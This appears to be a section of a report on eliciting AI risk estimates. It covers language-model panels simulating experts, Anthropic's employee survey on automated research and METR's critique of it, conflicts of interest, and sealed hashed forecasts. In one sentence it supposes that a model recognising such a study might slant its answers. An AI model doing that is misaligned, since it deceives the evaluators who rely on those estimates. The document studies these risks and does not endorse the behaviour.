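Human experts are too scarce to fill in a large risk model. The 22 specialists at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that few people have the understanding of both AI and the subject that useful estimates require. SaferAI could put only one of its nine risk models to a human panel. For the other eight, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values.

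Where Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities. They were also more confident and estimated a lower total risk, and the difference in total risk grew with the capability of the assumed AI. Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware questions with different language models and traced a consistent gap to an ambiguity about what the experts should assume. Clearer instructions made the answers agree. A human panel would need weeks or months to rerun a study like this.

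Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels predicted how well an AI agent had done on one of three hacking benchmarks, given the other agents' results. With the two leading models they tried, the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. The panels needed to know which agents they were judging. On one benchmark, Cybench, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.97 with the agents' names and −0.22 without names or descriptions. The ranges the panellists gave contained the actual result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

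This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but the hard part of estimating risk is inferring real harm from a score. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are built in the same way as those being assessed. A model that could recognise such a study might slant its answers. Simulated experts are useful for finding badly worded questions and estimating minor quantities, but humans should estimate the factors that most affect the total.

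Cooke's test questions also work on language models acting as experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that weighting a panel of models by their answers to such questions helped most when some of the models were unreliable. When all of them were strong, a simple average did about as well.

### What AI companies ask their staff

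In early 2026, Anthropic based a safety decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, and it relied on the survey because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in unusual detail.

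The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

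The survey supported Anthropic's finding that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. If the company had lost confidence that the model was below the threshold, its policy would have required more comprehensive risk reports. METR thought the survey and the rest of the published case were not enough, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

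METR rightly criticizes the answer options, because someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as someone who thought there was no chance. A 45% chance is hard to reconcile with "very low". METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up messages are a subtler problem, because they could correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose 20 employees answer the survey. Ten think the chance is above 50% and ten think it is below, but two in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The count is still 10 to 10. If the company then contacts only those who gave the more worrying answer, "above 50%", the two who ticked it by mistake will switch, and the count becomes 8 above and 12 below. The survey now understates the employees' concern, even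 though nobody lied or applied pressure. To avoid this bias, the company should recheck both kinds of answer or neither.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw no sign that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of them.

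Anthropic has published verdicts on biological weapons without probabilities. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model could help people make known weapons but had not crossed a higher threshold concerning new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the card for Mythos 5.1, it reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1, the public version, with the same biological safeguards as before. Readers can't tell whether "some uncertainty" means a 5% or a 40% chance that the model was over the threshold. Phrases such as "moderate confidence" in intelligence reports have the same problem. Anthropic could easily fix this by asking each of its biology assessors for a probability and publishing the range.

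### Money, managers and shared mistakes

Staff who own shares in the company may play down a danger that could delay a release, as they may in a market among employees. But in elicitation, there are no other traders to correct their optimism. Even staff who try to be honest may find reassuring arguments easier to accept.

The obvious remedy is to give outside experts access to the company's confidential information, and METR's review shows that this can work. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions, and had answered more than two dozen of its queries about the report in an earlier review. METR found the missing answer and expected Anthropic to correct its report as a result. But the review ran from 6 March to 27 April, by which time the model had long been on sale. Such reviews would better inform release decisions if they began while the company was still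 testing the model.

The nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic block publication of the review. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones. Anthropic reduced that danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so its suppression would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

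Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too, since a reviewer who depends on a company for access or income may hesitate to criticise it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. Participants in the workshop thought nobody should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning reviewers at random so companies can't choose the friendliest.

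Anonymity would protect staff from their managers. Anthropic's survey can't have been fully anonymous, because the company knew whom to message. An outside body could collect the answers, remove the names and pass on any follow-up questions. The workshop participants cited a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system set up because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. In a team of five, though, colleagues may recognise someone's reasoning without a name, so the outside body might have to summarise the reasons, as a Delphi facilitator does.

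Anonymity doesn't correct errors that experts share. The staff of one company read the same internal documents and use the same models in similar ways. Under the formula for correlated forecasts, 16 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent forecasters. Their errors need not favour the company. METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because software developers in its 2025 trial believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

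A larger survey would reduce chance variation. Even if 18% of the staff disagreed, there would be about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) that 15 randomly chosen employees would all say a model is below a threshold. But surveying even 200 people wouldn't correct a blind spot they all share. Adding a few outsiders who have read the same confidential files, and reporting their answers separately, would probably help more.

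### Keeping score in private

Outsiders can't learn whether an AI company's experts are usually right if their forecasts stay secret. The company could instead seal each forecast, which keeps it secret for now but lets outsiders check it later. To do this, the company puts the forecast in a file with a long random string and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. It publishes the code immediately and the file a year or two later. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't changed the forecast. Without the random string, an outsider could uncover the forecast early by trying every percentage from 0 to 100 until one produced the published code.

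A company could cheat by sealing many different forecasts and opening only the ones that came true. To prevent this, it should publish a numbered list of everything it has sealed, with the question and opening date for each, or give the list to a regulator if the questions are sensitive. Any forecast the company never opens should count against it.

A sealed question is no easier to settle than a public one, so the company should include some that will settle soon. It could ask its staff how many attempts outside testers will need to get past a new safeguard, or how often monitors will flag the next model in its first month of internal use. It could also use these as test questions in Cooke's model, to decide whose estimates of the larger risks deserve more weight. For questions that will never settle, the company could use reciprocal scoring between a staff panel and an outside panel given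 the same files.

A regulator could receive each expert's first answers directly, before anyone at the company could query them, and keep a copy of the question and the evidence. In Anthropic's case, the regulator would have seen five dissenting answers out of 16 and could have asked those employees what they meant. For California, requiring these individual answers would be a modest extension, since large developers already send it summaries.

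No AI company is publicly known to have tried either sealed staff forecasts or having a regulator as witness. Both would expose a company to lawsuits or bad publicity if its staff had privately given a high probability to a disaster that then happened, so managers might choose not to ask for forecasts. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. This protection should not cover a company that ignored what its experts told it. The participants also suggested tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details.
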